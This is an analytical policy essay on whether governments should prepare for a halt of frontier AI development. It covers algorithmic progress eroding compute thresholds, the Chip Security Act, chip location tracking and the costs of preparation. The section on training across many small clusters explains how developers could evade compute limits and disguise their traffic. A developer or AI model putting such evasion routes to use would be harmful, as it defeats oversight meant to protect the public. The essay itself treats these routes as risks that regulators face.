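The estimates cover different periods and stages of training. The estimate of 3 comes from a 2024 study of models from 2012 to 2023, which looked at pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The estimate of 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), in which Scher studied models from 2023 to 2025 and included later stages of training. He measured how quickly the computation needed to reach each of several levels of ability fell.

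Scher's results for individual levels ranged from about 2 times a year to about 30,000, so the overall figure depends heavily on how he combined them. The weighted average is about 60 and the median is 16. His guess for the following year was 20, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 200. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, a critic suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, had inflated the result. When Scher left them out, the weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16.

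Efficiency gains also seem to depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared transformers with an older design. According to Epoch AI, the transformer was 6 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The total gain is more than 20,000-fold when extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, but the experiments stopped far below that size.

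Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran experiments of up to 10^19 FLOP with methods and data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models 3.7 times, for a combined gain of about 44 times in six years, or slightly less than twofold a year. That rate is mildly reassuring about small secret projects, but 16 H100s could perform 10^19 FLOP in about ten minutes, so the result may not apply to what a hidden cluster could do in months.

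Whether anyone has already built the dangerous model also matters for a halt. Scher measured how quickly developers catch up with an existing model, when they know the goal is achievable and can train on that model's answers. They would have neither advantage if a halt came before anyone trained the dangerous model, so the threshold should erode more slowly than his figures suggest.

A halt might slow the research too, because the largest past advances took a lot of computation to develop and test, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. But a government that is only preparing for a halt can't count on that slowdown, because companies are still running large experiments and increasingly using AI to do the research. It seems reasonable to plan for the computation needed for a given capability to fall tenfold a year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26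 FLOP now would need only 10^24 FLOP, the draft's limit, in two years.

### Training across many small clusters

A developer could also evade a threshold by linking small clusters over the internet. A cluster of sixteen H100s performs about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, so about 200 of them could reach 10^26 FLOP in a year if they lost no time exchanging data. The chips would cost roughly $100 million. After two years of tenfold annual progress, two clusters would be enough.

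Real clusters would lose some time, but the methods are improving. Barnett points out that frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing research on distributed training, and that one project trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. Governments could limit the memory of undeclared clusters or lower the size at which owners must declare a cluster. They could also ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a competent group might disguise it.

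### Five preparations

Barnett recommends five measures, none of which forbids training a model. He expects them to cost relatively little but gives no figures.

| Measure | Main cost | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Track AI chips | Changes to new chips, and fewer direct sales to small buyers | Probably feasible for new chips, harder for those already sold |
| Keep the supply chain concentrated | Lost sales of chip-making machines, and friction with China | Export controls already do much of this |
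| Develop chip monitoring | Research funding | Early prototypes, not yet secure against a state |
| Track AI capabilities | Reporting by developers, and expert government staff | Some reporting laws exist, but testing is difficult |
| Pursue diplomacy | Little money, but some loss of secrecy | The United States and China have begun talks |

Chip tracking is the option closest to becoming law. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require a way to check whether exported AI chips have gone somewhere they aren't allowed. One method is to send a chip a signal and time its reply. If the reply arrives 2 milliseconds after the signal is sent, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light.

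In March the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia, a member of the association, told Representative Bill Foster that the tracking could be done. Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, recalled the company's reaction as "of course we can do this", but Nvidia put nothing in writing.

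The bill is much weaker than what Barnett wants. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and would accept periodic inspections instead of location signals. Rehman, who has no legal training, sensibly objects that owners could move chips before an expected inspection. The requirement also covers only chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. China would not agree to a halt without some way to check the far larger number of chips in the United States.

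Barnett would have new chips work only if they could securely confirm their location. He would also limit direct sales to small buyers, who would instead rent computing power from large cloud companies, so that most chips stay in a few places that are easy to find.

### Knowing when to stop

A government also has to recognise when it needs a halt. Barnett wants developers to report their models' capabilities, and suggests that inspectors could work permanently inside AI companies, as they do at American nuclear plants. But he concedes that nobody can reliably translate a test score into a level of risk. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also find that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

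Pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, may be a better measure. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki for developers to adopt common limits based partly on loss, and not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. More efficient pretraining reduces the loss, so such a limit would catch progress that a compute threshold misses.

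However, loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Inspectors would also need access to the model to measure loss, whereas they can estimate computation by looking at chips.

The first data on loss are hard to interpret. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. That could mean AI is speeding up research. But gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the delayed improvements all at once. A government tracking loss in November could not have told which explanation was right.

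### Whether preparation is worth the cost

Preparing for a halt is like paying for an option that the government may never use. It is worth the cost if

p × L > C

where p is the chance that a halt will be both needed and feasible, L is the loss it would prevent, after subtracting the benefits of AI that it would delay, and C is the cost of preparing. The figures below are invented.

| | Worried government | Sceptical government |
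|---|---|---|
| Chance that a halt becomes necessary | 10% | 1% |
| Chance that it is then feasible | 10% | 5% |
| Chance of both | 1% | 0.05% |
| Loss prevented | $10 trillion | $10 trillion |
| Expected benefit | $100 billion | $5 billion |
| Cost of preparing | $20 billion | $20 billion |

Only the worried government should prepare for a later halt, although the sceptical one could justify a cheaper programme, such as research on chip monitoring. A government can justify either programme even if it thinks a halt is unlikely. The worried one puts the chance that it will ever use the option at 1 in 100.

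This test overstates the benefit of preparation if a halt might be feasible anyway. Suppose the worried government has an 8 per cent chance of a feasible halt without preparation and a 10 per cent chance with it. Preparation then adds only 2 percentage points, and its expected benefit falls to $20 billion, which only just covers the cost. A very large L can also justify almost any cost. If the sceptical government valued human survival at $1,000 trillion, the expected benefit of preparation would be $500 billion, even with the same small probabilities.

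### Surveillance and concentrated power

A location check reveals where a chip is but not what it is computing, so it is much less intrusive than monitoring the computation. Chips that won't run without confirming their location are more dangerous, because whoever controls the confirmation can switch them off. A government could use that power against a company it disliked or a country in a trade dispute. The sudden suspension of Fable 5 makes this fear reasonable. Foreign buyers might also turn to Chinese chips, which would make the supply chain less concentrated.

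Tracking would probably add little to most buyers' direct costs. If it added 1 per cent to the price of a $31,000 chip, a company buying 100,000 chips would pay $31 million more on a $3.1 billion order. Limits on direct sales would be a bigger burden for a university or a hospital that wants to keep its data on its own machines. They would also give more business to the largest cloud companies. Several of these companies develop AI, and Barnett lists the influence of AI companies among the obstacles to a halt.

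### Drift towards prohibition

A serious objection is that a government able to stop AI development may do so without good reason, since, as Barnett says, the same infrastructure can be used to steer, slow or stop it. If preparation raised the chance of an unnecessary halt by 1 percentage point, and that halt would cost $5 trillion in lost benefits, the expected cost would be $50 billion. The worried government would still have an expected net gain of $30 billion, but at 2 percentage points it would have an expected net loss of $20 billion. A law could reduce the risk by making tracking powers expire unless legislators renew them, and by requiring a separate vote before any halt.

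Barnett's affiliation adds to the suspicion. In 2025 Barnett and Scher called a halt "the most credible path to avoiding human extinction", so preparing for one is a step towards something he already wants. His claim that the costs are small deserves the most scepticism, since he doesn't support it with numbers. But the arithmetic of a compute threshold doesn't depend on who does it, and Anthropic, which has the opposite financial interest, also treats a pause as an option. It wrote in June that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

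### Whether the window has already closed

Under Barnett's broad definition, a dangerous model may already exist. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026. If that counts as substantial help, developers have already trained models that Barnett thinks governments should have prevented. Open-weight models are only months behind, and many smuggled chips are already in China.

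He accepts that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early. That advice would be the same in any year, so it doesn't help determine whether they still have time. A later halt can also become less effective without becoming impossible. Large clusters are still useful despite today's open models, and a halt on the biggest training runs would still slow the developers closest to superintelligence, even if small groups carried on.

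A 50 per cent chance that a halt is no longer possible would cut the worried government's expected benefit from $100 billion to $50 billion, still well above the cost of preparing. Some of the spending would also be useful without a halt, since chip tracking makes smuggling harder and capability reports help regulators notice dangerous models.
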